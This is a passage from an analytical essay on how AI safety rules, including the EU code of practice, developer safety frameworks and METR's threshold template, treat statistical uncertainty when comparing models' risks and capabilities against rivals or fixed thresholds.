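Under the second reading, developers would benefit from running short tests, because with 20 questions per model, even a rise from 40% to 65% would not be significant at the 5% level. The third reading is a non-inferiority test, so a developer whose comparison was inconclusive would have to test for longer or do the full assessment.

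The rest of the code supports the third reading. Developers must allow for measurement errors and missing information "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin", and a recital endorses the precautionary principle where data are lacking. But the code gives no number for "negligible" or "sufficiently wide". Its glossary lists large samples and measures of statistical significance and power only as examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound. A developer could therefore adopt the second reading in good faith. The AI Office could prevent this by stating a margin and a confidence level for each benchmark.

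The condition must also hold on every benchmark. If two equally capable models take five unrelated benchmarks, the new one has only a 3% chance of scoring no higher on all five, ignoring ties. Under a strict reading with no allowance for error, almost every equally capable model would therefore fail. With non-inferiority tests, requiring the model to pass all five makes a false pass less likely, so the evaluator doesn't need a Bonferroni correction.

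When the clause is applied to the failure rates of an unresolved pair, its two readings can give opposite decisions. Suppose B is the reference and A is the new model. A's observed rate is lower, so it qualifies on the first reading. But the 95% interval for the difference allows A's rate to be up to 1.17 points higher, so A fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points. If A is the reference instead, B's observed rate is 0.1 points higher, so B does not qualify on the first reading unless that difference counts as negligible. But the interval allows B's rate to be at most 0.29 points higher, so B passes the non-inferiority test.

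The reference model's own risk may be uncertain too. A model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as a reference without completing the full assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Later models have to complete the assessment first. This requirement should limit how much small losses in safety add up from one release to the next, because a model can't become a reference just by resembling one.

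### Comparisons with open models and rivals

Another clause in the code exempts a model from the chapter's cybersecurity commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves gain little from stealing a model when they can download a better one.

This clause doesn't mention a margin of error. If a developer has to demonstrate that its model is inferior to an open one, an unresolved comparison doesn't qualify it for the exemption. If the developer only needs a lower score, it can qualify by chance, especially since one better open model is enough. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as each of ten open models. With no ties, there is a 10 in 11 chance that at least one of the ten scores higher on a benchmark. The developer could then claim the exemption even though its model isn't inferior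 to any of them.

Some developers make similar comparisons in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of these frameworks, found that several measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

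The case for such clauses rests on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what is already there. If attackers can already use an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one may prevent little harm, and legitimate users lose a useful tool. Marginal risk is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, but it works less well as a standard for a whole industry. Suppose the best available model helps with 10% of attempts at some attack, and five developers in turn each release a model that raises this share by 1 percentage point. Each developer can say that it added little, but together they have raised the share to 15%.

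Noisy estimates make this drift worse. Because of the winner's curse, a developer that looks for the riskiest rival will tend to find one whose risk estimate is too high. If the developer accepts that much risk for its own model, it may accept more than any rival actually poses. The rivals may also have used different tests, as GovAI found for biological risk.

When two models' risk intervals overlap, the release decision depends on what the developer has to show. The developer can release its model if the rule bars only models shown to be riskier than a rival's, but not if it has to show that the model is no riskier, within a stated margin. A framework that doesn't specify which standard applies lets the developer choose one after seeing the results.

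How a developer's safety promises handle uncertainty may soon matter in court. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but they find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promised to be no riskier than its competitors without mentioning uncertainty, it would be hard to prove that the developer broke that promise.

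### Fixed thresholds

With a fixed threshold, a regulator doesn't have to decide which model is safer. If the regulator requires a 95% upper bound below 0.5%, B passes and A doesn't. A can pass if it completes 298 more trials without a failure, regardless of B's results. With a threshold of 1%, both models already pass, and a buyer can choose between them on price or speed.

In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues propose, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with tolerance thresholds set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to policymakers.

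The EU code comes close to a fixed-threshold rule. Developers must define measurable risk tiers, apply their acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and proceed only if they determine the risks to be acceptable. But they write the criteria and choose the margin themselves, and the code allows qualitative risk estimates such as "moderate". Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks below 25% on defining risk tolerances, partly because many thresholds use words like "severe" with no stated way to measure them.

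METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has more precise thresholds. One covers models that can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours. Developers would still have to choose how to classify a model whose interval includes eight hours. On a different set of tasks, METR's time horizon intervals include eight hours for both Claude Opus 4.5 (2.8 to 12.2 hours, with an estimate of 5.3) and Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours, with an estimate of about 12).

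If a developer compares only the point estimates with the threshold, only Opus 4.6 counts as having reached it. If the developer assumes a model has reached the threshold unless its whole interval is below it, both models count. If the developer waits until the whole interval is above the threshold, neither does. The second rule is the safest for a dangerous capability because uncertainty then leads to more safeguards.

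For biological risk, the template presumes that a model is dangerous if it performs similarly on biological benchmarks to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers adopted extra safeguards as a precaution. An unresolved comparison would probably count as similar and lead to more safeguards, whereas similarity brings exemptions under the EU clause. A developer who wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to run a longer test, which is a better incentive than the EU clause provides on its loosest reading.

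Regulators may not know which of these choices a developer has made. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using criteria that developers partly define, and that developers don't have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. For thresholds, it would be useful to include whether the developer compared its risk estimate or the upper bound of the interval with the limit.
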